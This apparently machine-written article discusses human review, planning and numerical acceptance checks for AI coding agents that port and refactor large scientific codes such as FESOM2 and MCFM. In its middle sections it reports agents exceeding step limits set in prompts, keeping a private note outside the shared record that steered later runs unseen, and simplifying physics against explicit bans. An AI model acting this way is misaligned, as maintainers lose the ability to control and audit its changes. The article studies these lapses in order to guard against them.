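# Human oversight of AI coding agents on large scientific codebases: where expert review adds value and where it can be relaxed

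## Coding agents, long-lived scientific codes and the purpose of review

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can read and edit files, compile, run tests and try again. Research groups now use such agents to restructure and translate scientific programs that have grown over decades, including weather models, quantum chemistry packages such as GAMESS and particle physics event generators. These programs are too large for anyone to re-read after each change. Maintainers, who are responsible for a codebase over time and can accept or refuse changes, have to keep them correct. A maintainer who uses an agent has to plan the change, define what counts as a correct result, review the agent's work and decide whether to merge it. Nearly all published accounts of this practice date from 2026, and most are single case studies by the people who did the work, so reports of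 success warrant some caution.

### How an agent works through a task

Coding agents run on a simple loop. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a minimal agent for teaching and research whose central loop takes 18 lines of Python. A program sends the model a text containing the task, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as opening a file, searching for a name or running the tests. The program carries out the request, adds the output to the text and sends it back. This cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool request. Commercial agents work the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's Codex and reports that a single user instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

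On a Fortran simulation code, an agent might start a task by searching for the routine that the maintainer named, reading it and the files that call it, and writing a short plan. It edits a few files and compiles. If the compiler rejects a mismatched argument, the agent repairs the call. It runs the test suite, and if a case fails, it reads the output, edits again and reruns. When everything passes, it reports that the work is finished. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* groups these steps into gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

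In this process, agents correct their code only in response to messages from tools. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (Dueben, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) lists compilers, type systems, tests and benchmarks among the feedback that lets agents converge on working code. If no tool reports an error, the loop can end with that error still in the code. This happened in one of Valente's trials, where Ark had to make a toy shop program reject invalid orders. Ark handled the invalid inputs that the visible tests covered, so those tests all passed. A hidden test then supplied a customer record without an identifier, and the program failed with the wrong kind of error.

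### What carries over, and what does not fit

The model keeps nothing between calls, so the program must send it everything the next step depends on. The context window limits how much text fits in a call. Bolin defines it as the maximum number of tokens (fragments of words) that the model can use in one call, including both input and output. When a long task fills the window, the agent compacts the history by replacing it with a shorter summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how this can go wrong when an agent runs tests and the long output overflows the window. If the summary keeps the model's earlier remarks but drops the test output, the agent loses the details of the failure that it needs to fix the bug. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation can be lost in the same way, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file.

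Files also persist from one session to the next. A new session starts with an empty history and reads the code on disk, any notes the agent saved earlier, and the project's specification file, a version-controlled text that gives the rules, scope and plan. Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, based their whole method on this. They ran agents fourteen times on the same job, which was to translate parts of MCFM, a Fortran program for collider physics, into C++. They kept the specification, plan, log and human approvals in a shared repository, where another agent or a colleague could pick up the work.

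Such files inform the model but do not bind it. Anthropic describes its own instruction files as context, not enforced rules. When Dhruv and colleagues stated a limit of 30 steps per phase only in the prompt, one phase ran to 67. In one run, Claude Code also flagged an awkward file for human review and saved a private note about it outside the shared repository. Three later runs read the note and skipped the file's entire directory, and the team's own records did not show why. The note happened to be sensible, but Dhruv and colleagues concede that a mistaken one would have spread unnoticed in the same way.

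Context windows can now hold entire repositories, according to *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026), but output quality tends to fall as the text gets longer. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) cites a strong model whose score on a long software benchmark dropped from 29% to 3% as the window grew from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. The figure is second-hand and newer models may do better, but other research also finds that performance declines with length. So current agents, as Dueben and colleagues note, often search the code and retrieve the parts they need instead of loading all of it. Their edits then depend on which files the searches find.

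Those searches can miss a lot. In the MCFM work, a documentation tool that mapped dependencies between files found only eight dependents for a file defining basic number types, when more than 200 files used it. The tool counted a type only where it appeared as a function argument and missed ordinary declarations, which made up nearly all the uses.

### How large a task agents handle

The usual measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes it as the human completion time of software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve to each agent's results (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12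 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

The horizon has been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. At that rate, 12 hours in February would grow to more than 50 by November, though this extrapolates from a very uncertain number. METR published its own update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also calls those capabilities harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds models weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs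 useful.

An agent might thus complete a week-long refactor, but a 50% horizon also means that half the attempts at that length fail. METR can identify the failures because most of its tasks, as Lee points out, are well defined and easy to verify, whereas a maintainer often has no reference solution to check against.

### What sets scientific codes apart

The lack of a known correct answer to check against is a bigger problem for scientific codes than for most software. Dhruv and colleagues describe programs that carry decades of modifications and domain knowledge rarely documented in the published literature. Usually, they write, only someone who understands the science can change these programs safely. A strange constant in a loop may be an old mistake or the fix for an instability that took months to find, and few people could say which. Many users never read the code. Ho (2026), in *Aether.jl*,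 describes production codes in astrophysics that remain black boxes, "run but never read". Ho used agents to build a new code from an empty repository, and regards the use of agents over the lifetime of a large scientific code as an open question.

Older programs also keep much of their data in global state, variables that any routine can read or overwrite without the call showing it. To understand what a routine does, a reader has to know what ran before it. The programs also have many options for different physical schemes, grids and machines. Twenty independent on/off switches allow more than a million combinations, and each run uses only one. A test suite covers only a few of them, so every test can pass without running large parts of the source.

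A computer stores a real number to a fixed number of digits, about sixteen in the common double precision format, and rounds after each operation, so the result of a sum depends on its order. In double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes out as 1. Real codes seldom lose this much, but the last digit or two of a result can change when a refactor merges two loops, a compiler regroups a sum, or the program runs on a different number of processors. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, those differences grow until two runs produce different weather for the same day. A correct change can therefore fail a bit-for-bit comparison, which passes only if two outputs are identical to the last digit. The maintainer cannot tell from altered output alone whether the agent reordered a sum or broke the physics.

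Crashes are easy to notice, but a scientific program with a wrong coefficient usually runs to the end and prints a reasonable-looking number. Some errors do not change the number at all. For example, one file in MCFM names four levels of numeric precision. Of six runs that Dhruv and colleagues compare, two translated these names into C++ types and four replaced them with plain integers. Both versions passed every test because the converted code never used the names, but the integers would have caused problems for the first person who did.

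### What review is for

On most shared projects, contributors propose changes through pull requests, which others review before the changes join the shared code. Opening a pull request usually triggers continuous integration, a service that automatically builds the program and runs its tests. Nobody needs to read the change if the build breaks. Once it passes, one or more people read the change, line by line if the review is strict, and a maintainer accepts it, asks for revisions or rejects it.

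Reviewers look for defects, especially those that tests miss, such as a wrong sign, a missing unit conversion or an overlooked case. They also protect the design constraints that a large program relies on, such as which routine owns a piece of data or the order in which routines run. A change can give correct answers today and still break a constraint that later work depends on. After a review, at least two people know what changed and why, which matters in a group of three where one is about to finish a doctorate. Approval also makes a named person accountable for the code if a published result turns out to be wrong.

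Agents make it particularly hard to spread knowledge of the code. When a person writes code, that person understands it before review starts. O'Brien (2026), in *Who is scientific code for?*, calls this a longstanding assumption of research with code and observes that it no longer holds. She watched four scientific programmers work with agents, and each kept track of the reasons for changes differently. A postdoctoral researcher let the agent commit freely on a side branch but kept each merged diff small, because he thought a human should understand only the merged changes. A software engineer typed every commit message by hand, like a lab notebook entry. A third participant reviewed the specifications but did not read the code. The fourth used no version control for his code and relied on chat logs and a single growing script. Four cases cannot show how common these practices are, but a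 colleague who inherited all the projects would have to look for the reasoning in a different place in each.

Code review has never been universal in science. O'Brien cites surveys that found it is not widely practised and studies that found many projects have only a few contributors. A group that never reviewed its students' code loses little by not reviewing an agent's, although the agent writes far more code.

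### A small invasive refactor

An invasive refactor is a change to structures that many parts of a program depend on, meant to leave its results unchanged. Replacing a global array with data that routines pass to each other explicitly is a standard example. Here a toy weather model keeps its temperatures in a global array:

```fortran
module state
  real(8) :: temp(1000)
end module

subroutine heat(dt)
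  use state
  real(8) :: dt
  temp = temp + 0.1d0*dt
end subroutine
```

After the change, the caller hands the array over:

```fortran
subroutine heat(temp, dt)
  real(8) :: temp(1000), dt
  temp = temp + 0.1d0*dt
end subroutine
```

The arithmetic is the same, and the call now shows which data the routine uses, which makes `heat` easier to test on its own or move to a graphics processor. But every routine that calls `heat` must now have the array to pass to it, and so must every routine that calls those. In a real model, the edit can change hundreds of files.

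Suppose the agent converts all of them except `rain`, a routine that calculates condensation and runs only when the user selects a certain cloud scheme. `rain` still compiles because the old module still exists, but it now reads a global array that nothing updates any more. If the air has warmed from 280 to 283 kelvin, `rain` still uses 280, a temperature at which the saturation vapour pressure is nearly a fifth lower. The model then produces rain too soon, but its output looks plausible. A test that uses a different cloud scheme never runs `rain`, so its results still match to the last digit. An experienced reviewer might never spot the omission by reading the code, but would ask the agent to delete the old array, which would make the build fail at `rain`.

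Valente's agent left a similar job unfinished. Asked to rename a function in the toy shop program, it changed the definition and the visible test but missed other places that used the old name. The visible tests passed, but when the hidden tests ran, Python stopped with an import error. `rain` would not produce such an error. The trial was run only once, with a small model, gpt-5.4-mini, so it is weak evidence of how often stronger agents make this kind of mistake.

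Errors like these would matter less if people could read all the code. In one of the MCFM runs, the agents finished fifteen Fortran files in 43 minutes, including checks, and the plan called for replacing each file with three new ones: an implementation, a header and an interface. A reviewer keeping pace would have under three minutes for each set. Dhruv and colleagues made the agents wait instead, and did not let them start a new group of files while three finished groups awaited approval. *Who is scientific code for?* describes the same problem for scientists, who are offered more complexity than any one person can review and understand. *The End of Code Review* (2026) claims in its subtitle that coding agents supersede human inspection.

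Coding agents have made writing code many times faster without a similar gain in the speed of reading it. Line-by-line review used to find defects, protect the design, spread knowledge and assign responsibility in a single pass. When there is too much code to review this way, there is no reason why all four purposes should need the same reader or the same amount of reading. The question is which of them still need an expert.

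## Planning the change before the agent writes code

A maintainer who cannot read everything an agent writes can still decide beforehand what the agent may change and which results will count as correct. Teams that port scientific codes with agents tend to plan in the same order. They first fix the scope, including which of the program's options to support, and then list the kinds of change the agent must not make. Next, they divide the job into stages that can each have a strict check. Finally, they write the plan to a file, and a person approves it before the agent starts coding. The fullest account of these steps describes the port of an ocean model, a port that the lead author had already tried once and failed to complete.

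### Fixing the scope of the FESOM2 port

FESOM2 simulates the world's oceans and sea ice on a mesh of triangles. *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (Koldunov, Cheedela and colleagues, 2026) describes porting it from Fortran to C and then to C++ with Kokkos, a library that lets the same source code run on both ordinary processors and graphics processors (GPUs). The team used Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model.

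The full FESOM2 distribution has about 269,000 lines of Fortran. The team chose one standard ocean and sea-ice configuration, which uses about 74,000 of them, and left out biogeochemistry, coupling to an atmosphere model and many output options. Users configure a FESOM2 run through compile-time switches and settings files, which override defaults in the source, so many calculations exist in several versions and only one is active in a given run. The agent often followed a plausible but inactive branch, or copied a default that the experiment's settings file replaced. The C version, at about 20,000 lines, implements only the chosen configuration, so the agent no longer had to guess which branch or value applied when it moved on to C++.

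The team could narrow the scope this way because the port was a new program and the Fortran stayed in service. The port still lacks restart files and several physics packages, and Koldunov and colleagues do not present it as a full replacement. A maintainer who refactors a model in place has less freedom. In the toy weather model above, `rain` belongs to a cloud scheme that some users need, so the plan cannot drop it. The plan can still list the configurations that the checks will run, so readers can see which ones will go untested.

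### Forbidding improvements

The first attempt at the port failed because of an accumulation of small, intended improvements. One replaced the formulas for how seawater expands with heat and salt with linear ones, which gave the wrong depth for the ocean's surface boundary layer. Another replaced a lookup table in the vertical-mixing scheme with a formula that gave the wrong magnitudes. A third divided by a ratio of volumes where the Fortran multiplied by a ratio of areas, and the mesh pattern appeared in the results. Each time, the output looked plausible and finding the cause took weeks.

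For the second attempt, the team told the agent to translate line by line and never to simplify, approximate or improve. The team allowed only three mechanical changes: array indices could start at 0 instead of 1, arrays could follow C's storage order, and global variables could become fields of a structure that routines pass to each other. The Fortran was known to run stably, so any other difference in behaviour had to be a bug in the port.

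Having the original Fortran to compare against shortened arguments about the physics. When the team raised the time step from 500 seconds to the production value of 1,800, the port became unstable. The Fortran ran well at 1,800 seconds, so nobody had to ask whether the equations allowed such a long step. The fault lay in how the port divided work between processors. Each processor handles part of the mesh and keeps a halo, a copy of neighbouring points that belong to other processors. In the Fortran, the loop that set two coefficients covered both the processor's own points and the halo, but the translated loop left out the halo. Neighbouring processors then calculated different wind stresses for the triangles they shared, and the sea surface no longer conserved water.

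The most damaging error was a single wrong constant. FESOM2 steps forward in time by combining the rates of change from the last two steps, with weights 1.5 + ε and −(0.5 + ε), where the small offset ε keeps the scheme stable. The Fortran code sets ε to 0.1, but the port used 10⁻⁹, and a comment in the code stated a wrong value as fact. With almost no offset, a pure oscillation grows slightly at every step. The growth per step rises with the fourth power of the step length, so it is about 170 times larger at 1,800 seconds than at 500. Short tests with a short time step missed the problem, but at the production step the central Arctic became unstable after about 110 simulated days. The team lost several working sessions before it made a rule that any claim about a constant must quote the file, the line and the value found there, so a person can check the claim by opening one file.

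The agent did not fully follow the ban on improvements. The early C version used a cruder scheme for moving heat and salt horizontally and deposited all sunlight in the top layer of water. These shortcuts caused salinity errors at river mouths and made the surface too warm, and the team later replaced both with faithful translations. Koldunov and colleagues report that the agent consistently tended to simplify unless people repeatedly constrained it. *ForTress* (2026), a system for translating Fortran to Python, relies less on the model following instructions. It turns recurring translation decisions into executable rules, so the same construct is translated the same way every time. It has translated about 105,600 lines. Its developers built it partly because model-written translations can pass regression tests and still change what the program means.

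### A separate check for each stage

Translating Fortran directly into GPU code mixes errors in the formulas with errors in parallel execution. To keep these separate, Koldunov and colleagues translated the Fortran to C first, then to GPU code, and held each step to the strictest test it could meet.

A new language and compiler change the rounding, so the C version could not match the Fortran bit for bit. The team ran both for five simulated years with the same weather data. The five-year averages of sea-surface temperature differed by 0.006 °C (root mean square) and those of salinity by 0.002 units, and below 700 metres the differences were statistically zero. Sea-ice velocity agreed less well, with a correlation of about 0.92. Koldunov and colleagues do not report any limits set before the run, so readers must decide whether 0.92 is good enough. The plan should state such limits before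 anyone has seen the results and has a reason to accept them.

The C and Kokkos versions could share a compiler, so the team required identical output on CPUs. The two versions matched byte for byte in every field of thirteen monthly snapshots over a simulated year of 17,280 steps. GPUs add numbers in a varying order, so the team went back to statistical agreement for GPU runs. Sea-surface temperature after a year had a correlation of 1.0 with the C version and a bias of 0.0001 °C. Before each commit, a twenty-step run also checked that differences in every field stayed below a fixed limit. A real bug typically produced differences about a thousand times larger than normal rounding did.

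Each stage also had smaller checks. In the first phase of the C port, an ocean at rest had to stay at rest, and a bump in the sea surface had to travel as a wave at the expected speed. Much of this early work ran on a mesh of only 3,140 surface points, where a thousand time steps took under a minute. Each phase that added new physics also added a switch to turn it off, and with that physics off, the output had to match the previous version byte for byte. During the Kokkos stage, the old C version of each converted routine, or kernel, stayed in the program. The model could run both versions on the same live data and record the largest difference, which had to be zero on a single processor thread.

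Koldunov and colleagues list the mistakes that recurred, each with the check that exposes it:

| Mistake in the port | Effect | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant copied wrongly | Instability after months of simulated time | Runs of one to two years at production settings, and the rule on quoting file, line and value |
| Loop skips the halo | Results go wrong at some processor counts only | A probe that refreshes a copy of each field and reports any halo value that changes |
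| Field exists but no routine calculates it | Field stays at zero until a later phase reads it | Permanent check that fields lie within their physical range |
| Wrong spacing between columns in an array | A gradient about a thousand times too large, and a crash at the second step | Comparison of single kernels |
| Value stored per mesh point but used per triangle, or the reverse | Wrong layer thicknesses | Dump of selected variables after each of about seventeen parts of a time step |
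| Source default used instead of the experiment's setting | Steady regional bias | Multi-year comparison with the Fortran |

None of these checks requires anyone to read the whole port, and Koldunov and colleagues credit them, rather than manual inspection, with catching the errors with little effort. Comparing the port with reference output was not enough to catch the error in the third row, because the reference left the same field empty at that phase and the two versions agreed.

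### The plan file, and what people did

The port took many short sessions. Before each major step, people discussed the direction with the agent, which then wrote a plan to a file. Later sessions started from that file. One supporting file collected mistakes and their fixes, and another recorded where each session had stopped, which reference run to use and what to do next.

Claude Code ran in auto-accept mode, so it edited files without asking each time. The experts set the strategy, reviewed plans and diffs, and authorised the few departures from the original. They also recognised subtle physical errors that the checks had detected without showing the cause. The agent translated, built the test tools, debugged and wrote documentation. The team committed code on ten days for the C version and on seven for the Kokkos version. Koldunov and colleagues do not count the experts' hours, so the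 saving in expert time is unknown.

Koldunov and colleagues call the port a worked example, not a controlled experiment. The earlier failed attempt is the nearest thing to a control, but the team tightened several practices after it, so comparing the two attempts cannot show how much each practice helped. The C stage also leaves an extra codebase to build, document and maintain. They suggest testing the C stage against a direct translation to Kokkos, with several models and the same checks.

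### Approval that the agent cannot give itself

In the FESOM2 port, people reviewed plans in conversation with the agent. For the MCFM translation, Dhruv and colleagues have a person record each approval in a separate file that the agent can read but must not change. In their shared repository, the "Lab Notebook", domain experts write the specification and the plan, and software engineers write the tools. The plan sets out what the agent does in each round, how it chooses and checks files, and when it stops. The agent may write only to its log.

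Agents translate files in groups of about five, choosing only files whose dependencies they have already translated. A script first alters each translated file and checks that a benchmark result changes, which shows that the benchmark runs the file. The unaltered file must then reproduce the reference value within a tolerance. Another script stops agents from opening a new group if three groups are awaiting approval, or if any group awaiting approval contains a failed file. The limit of three groups means that agents can translate at most about fifteen files based on a misunderstanding before someone has to review them.

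How strictly these rules are enforced depends on the program that runs the agents. CodeScribe, the team's open-source orchestrator, inspects every tool call and blocks edits to protected files, and none of its runs exceeded the step limits. The Claude Code agents that overran their limits had an unrestricted shell and no such checks. A maintainer who relies on an approval point should therefore use file permissions or a similar barrier to stop agents from writing the approval themselves.

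The experiments also compared a run that split the work among many parallel agents with one that used a single author and a single reviewer. Both runs used the same model and finished the same fifteen files. At list prices, the parallel run cost $43.68 and the author-reviewer run cost $17.76, because every parallel agent had to read the same background material. Each figure comes from a single run.

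The agents translated MCFM's precision names in conflicting ways because of a gap in the specification that all fourteen runs shared. Dhruv and colleagues conclude that a person should handle any file that does not fit the specification. A plan can include an instruction for the agent to stop and ask when it reaches such a file. The runs measured the agents' cost and behaviour up to the approval point, but not how many errors people caught there.

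### Replacing one subroutine at a time

A third way to stage the work keeps the program running throughout. Marinov and Sfiligoi (2026), in *Structuring agentic AI for HPC code modernization*, used it on NMAP-RKPM, a solid mechanics code of roughly 60,000 lines. They replaced the body of each Fortran subroutine with a call to new C++ code and left its name and arguments alone. Applied to `heat` from the toy weather model, the Fortran side becomes a thin wrapper:

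```fortran
subroutine heat(temp, dt)
  use iso_c_binding, only: c_double
  real(c_double) :: temp(1000), dt
  interface
    subroutine heat_c(temp, dt) bind(c)
      import :: c_double
      real(c_double) :: temp(1000), dt
    end subroutine
  end interface
  call heat_c(temp, dt)
end subroutine
```

The calculation moves to C++:

```cpp
extern "C" void heat_c(double* temp, const double* dt) {
  for (int i = 0; i < 1000; i++)
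    temp[i] = temp[i] + 0.1 * (*dt);
}
```

The rest of the model calls `heat` as before. Marinov and Sfiligoi compiled and tested after every replacement, so if a test failed, they knew which routine to suspect. They kept the rules in a file they called a translation contract, which the agent read before each prompt. The rules required the agent to preserve the original behaviour exactly, to confine the shift from 1-based to 0-based indices to the layer between the languages, and to ask whenever it met a case the file did not cover. They also translated several routines by hand and gave them to the agent as templates.

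The method works only if a routine's arguments include all the data it uses. Marinov and Sfiligoi had already spent two to three months putting the code into this form so that they could run the main loop on several threads. They made every routine inside the loop `PURE`, a Fortran label that makes the compiler reject hidden changes to shared data, and had an agent move the global variables into the argument lists. The agent failed when they asked it to convert a complex upper-level routine in one go, but succeeded when they started from the smallest routines and worked upwards. One person then translated the 10,000 to 15,000 lines of the main loop into C++ in less than two weeks.

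The approach failed for the higher-level routines that set up and direct the simulation, because they changed more than 500 global variables, far too many to pass as arguments. The agent ran out of context and produced code that compiled but failed the numerical tests. Marinov and Sfiligoi then reversed direction and began at the main program. A C++ structure now held the data, and a routine copied it back into the Fortran globals for the subroutines still to be translated. They also separated planning from editing. A model at a high reasoning setting studied a routine and wrote a plan without translating anything. The same model or a cheaper one, at a lower setting, then carried out the plan one block at a time, with a build and tests after each block. This part took another month and a half.

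Marinov and Sfiligoi kept the wrappers until the end as examples for the agent, but in difficult places the agent wrote new C++ that called the wrappers instead of the new functions. They now advise removing each wrapper as soon as nothing depends on it, so a plan should specify when to remove temporary code.

Koldunov and colleagues considered it impractical to test Fortran procedures one by one because so much of the procedures' data was hidden. Once the C version had made the data explicit, they could test single kernels too. Both projects suggest making the data flow explicit before replacing routines. *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks* (2026) reports that models perform worse when the task extends beyond isolated functions, largely because of dependencies between files and complicated build systems, which is another reason to keep the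 units small.

The wrapper method suits a program that has to stay in use while it changes. *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization* (2026) describes a similar constraint in the conversion of GAMESS to modern Fortran. The agents worked on one file in a million-line program and could not alter the other files that call it. A separate port like that of FESOM2 makes more sense when the old program can be left unchanged as a reference. The Lab Notebook's approvals work with either approach, and the MCFM team combined them with wrappers.

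### Who writes the plan

Like scientific teams, professional software developers keep control of the plan. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers work with agents and surveyed 99 more between August and October 2025. Eleven of the 13 were building new features, and all eleven controlled the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised the agent's draft, and one asked the agent to polish an existing plan. Two of the plans had 70 or more steps, but the developers never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. The median across the group was 1.8 steps per prompt.

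In the survey, 28 respondents said agents were suitable for following a well-defined plan and two said they were not. For high-level planning, such as project architecture, 13 considered them suitable and 23 unsuitable. For work with existing or legacy code, three considered them suitable and 17 unsuitable, which is a concern for teams that maintain decades-old Fortran models. No respondent thought agents could replace human decisions.

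These numbers reflect developers' preferences, and Huang and colleagues did not measure whether planned work contained fewer defects. They recruited survey participants from people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, only 6% of those contacted replied, and each observation lasted 45 minutes. The models have also improved since. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) compared 2025 blog posts by four early adopters with a 2026 survey of practitioners. The early adopters let agents draft specifications but made architectural decisions themselves. By 2026 agents were doing much more of the work, though people were still accountable.

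Expert planners are useful in scientific code because they can supply requirements that are hard for an agent to find. An agent can map which routines use a variable, as one did for Marinov and Sfiligoi, and may draft a good plan. It is much harder for an agent to determine that users depend on a cloud scheme no test covers, or how large a change in sea-ice velocity oceanographers will tolerate. A maintainer short of time can let the agent draft the steps and focus the review on the scope, the forbidden changes and the acceptance limits.

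### When to depart from the original

The literal-translation rule gives the reviewer a simple test, but an instruction to translate line by line does not guarantee a literal translation. *Wrap or Rewrite?* (Mockus, 2026) examined a Rust translation of a 1989 Fortran library for finding the minimum of a function. One routine took 13.9 seconds on a 20-dimensional problem, compared with 1.16 seconds for the original. The line-by-line translation had dropped two rules that stop a calculation early once it cannot affect the outcome, apparently because they looked like incidental jumps in the code. After Mockus restored them, 168 of 200 recorded values matched the original exactly and the rest differed by one unit in the last place.

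Even permitted changes can go wrong. Fortran and C-like languages store tables of numbers in different orders, and the Rust version had transposed two of the five coefficient tables in its test functions. An earlier version in the R language had transposed all five. One of the wrong functions still had its minimum at about the right depth and in the right region, so a summary of the results looked fine. Mockus found the error by running the old and new code side by side and comparing every step of the search. He advises keeping the original program runnable inside the test suite, which is worth including in any plan.

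The stronger objection to literal translation is that it copies old mistakes, and the 1989 library had several. When someone converted one routine to double precision, they renamed two limits where the program calculates them but not in the nine places that use them, so the routine worked with zeros. Another routine could read a variable before it was set. The library's developers had fixed this bug in one copy of the code but missed the other. Mockus claims that only side-by-side runs revealed the important defects, although he also reports that a compiler warning flagged this second bug. A perfectly literal port would have reproduced both bugs and passed every comparison with the original.

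A faithful port also preserves awkward structure. FESOM2 uses two contradictory conventions for river runoff, depending on which sea-ice option is active, and a reader can easily count the water twice. After a faithful port, the next maintainer can make the same mistake. Preserving structure is a more direct problem for an invasive refactor, because bad structure is usually the reason for the work. The plan for a refactor therefore has to separate changes to the arithmetic from changes to the code's organisation. For instance, the agent may move a global array into an argument list, but may not reorder the sum that uses it.

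It is best to fix known bugs in the original code before translating it. Mockus patched the Fortran, so his reference already contained the fixes. Once scientists have accepted how a fix changes the results, the port has to match the fixed version, and any remaining difference is a bug. If the agent fixes the bug during translation instead, it is hard to tell intended changes in the output from accidental ones. For the same reason, faster algorithms and cleaner formulas can wait until the literal translation has passed its checks.

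Other departures from the original code make sense from the start. Koldunov and colleagues designed a smaller writer for time averages instead of translating FESOM2's output code. This part is separate from the physics, and people can inspect its files on their own. Language features with no equivalent in the target language also need to be settled before translation begins, as the precision levels in MCFM showed.

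A change that adds something new may have no original program to follow. Hung and Yeung (2025), in *Re-opening open-source science through AI assisted development*, extended STAR, a program that matches RNA sequences to a genome, to process data from a newer laboratory method. Until then, only the vendor's proprietary software could do this. One scientist worked with agents for six weeks and added 16,064 lines of C++. In their workflow, a human architect divides the job into modules that can be tested separately, prepares trusted test data for each, and adds the modules to the main program only after they pass. Regression tests protect the existing functions. Hung and Yeung report success but give no accuracy figures in their short paper. The test data serve as the reference for the new functions, so if the scientist who prepares them has misunderstood the method, code with the same misunderstanding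 will pass.

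## Choosing the numerical check that decides acceptance

To decide whether an agent's change is acceptable, a maintainer can run the old and new versions on the same input and compare the outputs. A bit-for-bit comparison allows no difference, while a tolerance comparison allows differences below a stated amount. An ensemble test compares the statistics of many slightly perturbed runs of each version. Maintainers should use the strictest comparison that a correct change could pass, because a looser one lets more errors through and leaves people with more results to interpret.

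### What each comparison needs and what it can miss

A bit-for-bit comparison works only if the change leaves every rounding step as it was. *HECT* (2020), a paper on testing climate models, reports that the Community Earth System Model (CESM) gives identical output whenever it starts from the same initial conditions on the same computing system. A new language, compiler or processor count can change the output. An invasive refactor usually keeps all three, so its maintainer can often require identical output, unlike the author of a port. Compiling both versions with little optimisation for the test helps, and *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization* did this for GAMESS. Running the old program twice and comparing the files shows in advance whether the method can work, because no new version will reliably match a program that does not reproduce its own output. A bit-for-bit pass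 covers only the code that ran and the values compared, so it can miss an error in a routine like `rain` that the test never calls.

When the rounding has to change, a tolerance comparison can still check a single routine or a short run, before small differences grow, but it misses any error below its limit. Suppose an agent mistypes the 0.1 in `heat` as 0.100001. The heating is wrong by one part in 100,000, but most of the temperature was there before the heating began, so the relative error in the temperature always stays below 10⁻⁵. A test with a limit of 10⁻⁵ would pass however long it ran, while a bit-for-bit comparison would fail at the first step.

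Longer runs of a chaotic model need an ensemble test. *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (2015) introduced one for CESM. Developers run the trusted version many times with tiny differences in the starting conditions to see how much the results vary by chance. They then check whether runs of the changed version fall within that spread. *The ensemble consistency test* (Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for setting up a faster variant for other models and balancing its sensitivity against the amount of computing it needs.

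An ensemble test can overlook a real change in the simulated climate. The CESM test averages each variable over the globe, and *HECT* warns that losing information this way makes the test less likely to flag changes that matter. A warm error in one ocean and an equal cold error in another would cancel in the average. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (Altuntas, Baker and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test also shows only whether new results are statistically distinguishable from old ones, not whether either set is correct. It suits changes that should not alter the scientific conclusions, such as a new compiler. When developers add a physical process, the results are supposed to change, so experts compare them with control runs and observations, which Altuntas and colleagues call time-consuming and subjective.

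Strict comparisons save expert time because an identical file needs no interpretation. The maintainer can often arrange the work so that most of it meets the strictest standard. Koldunov and colleagues did this in the FESOM2 port by using statistical checks only for the steps where rounding had to change. If a refactoring plan separates reorganisation from changes to the arithmetic, the maintainer can compare the reorganised code's output bit for bit and use a tolerance only for the arithmetic changes.

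### Checking 162 kernels of a weather model

CReSS is a weather model that researchers have developed since 1998 and use to study typhoons and heavy rain. In *Validation-Centric AI-Assisted GPU Porting of a 250,000+ Line Legacy Weather Simulation Code*, Hoshino, Kato and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code to port it to GPUs. The model has about 260,000 lines of Fortran, with 387 regions marked for parallel execution. The team ported the 162 regions that ran in a simulation of a September 2022 typhoon over the western Pacific.

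The agent added code to the original program to save each kernel's inputs and outputs to files. Made-up inputs would have tested the kernels poorly, because realistic values arise only after a long initialisation and many steps of interacting physics. The simulation had about 100 million grid points and ran for 360 time steps, or 30 simulated minutes. The saved data came from each kernel's last call, when the weather had had the most time to develop.

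For each kernel, the agent wrote a small standalone program that read the dumped inputs and ran the original CPU code on them. If the result did not match the dumped output, the test program was wrong, perhaps because a variable was missing. Once it matched, the agent wrote a GPU version and compared that with the same dumped output. Both comparisons used a relative error for every element of every output array:

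e = |new − reference| / max(|reference|, 10⁻²⁰)

A kernel passed if its largest e was no more than 10⁻⁵. The 10⁻²⁰ floor prevents division by zero. CReSS stores numbers in single precision, with about seven digits, so the limit allows differences in roughly the last two. Using the largest error instead of the average makes the check much more sensitive, because a value that is wrong by 100% at one of 100 million points adds only 10⁻⁸ to the average.

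When a GPU kernel failed, the agent and a developer first looked for mistakes in the new code and corrected any they found. Five kernels still exceeded the limit after that, each at a single element, and the team discussed them with the CReSS developers:

| Kernel | What differed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| `bruntv` | Branch that depends on `t <= tlow` | A tiny difference in temperature crossed the threshold |
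| `siadjst` | Branch that depends on `qi > dqi` | A small difference changed a condition in the cloud physics |
| `swadjst` | Branch that depends on `qc > dqc` | A small difference changed a condition in the cloud physics |
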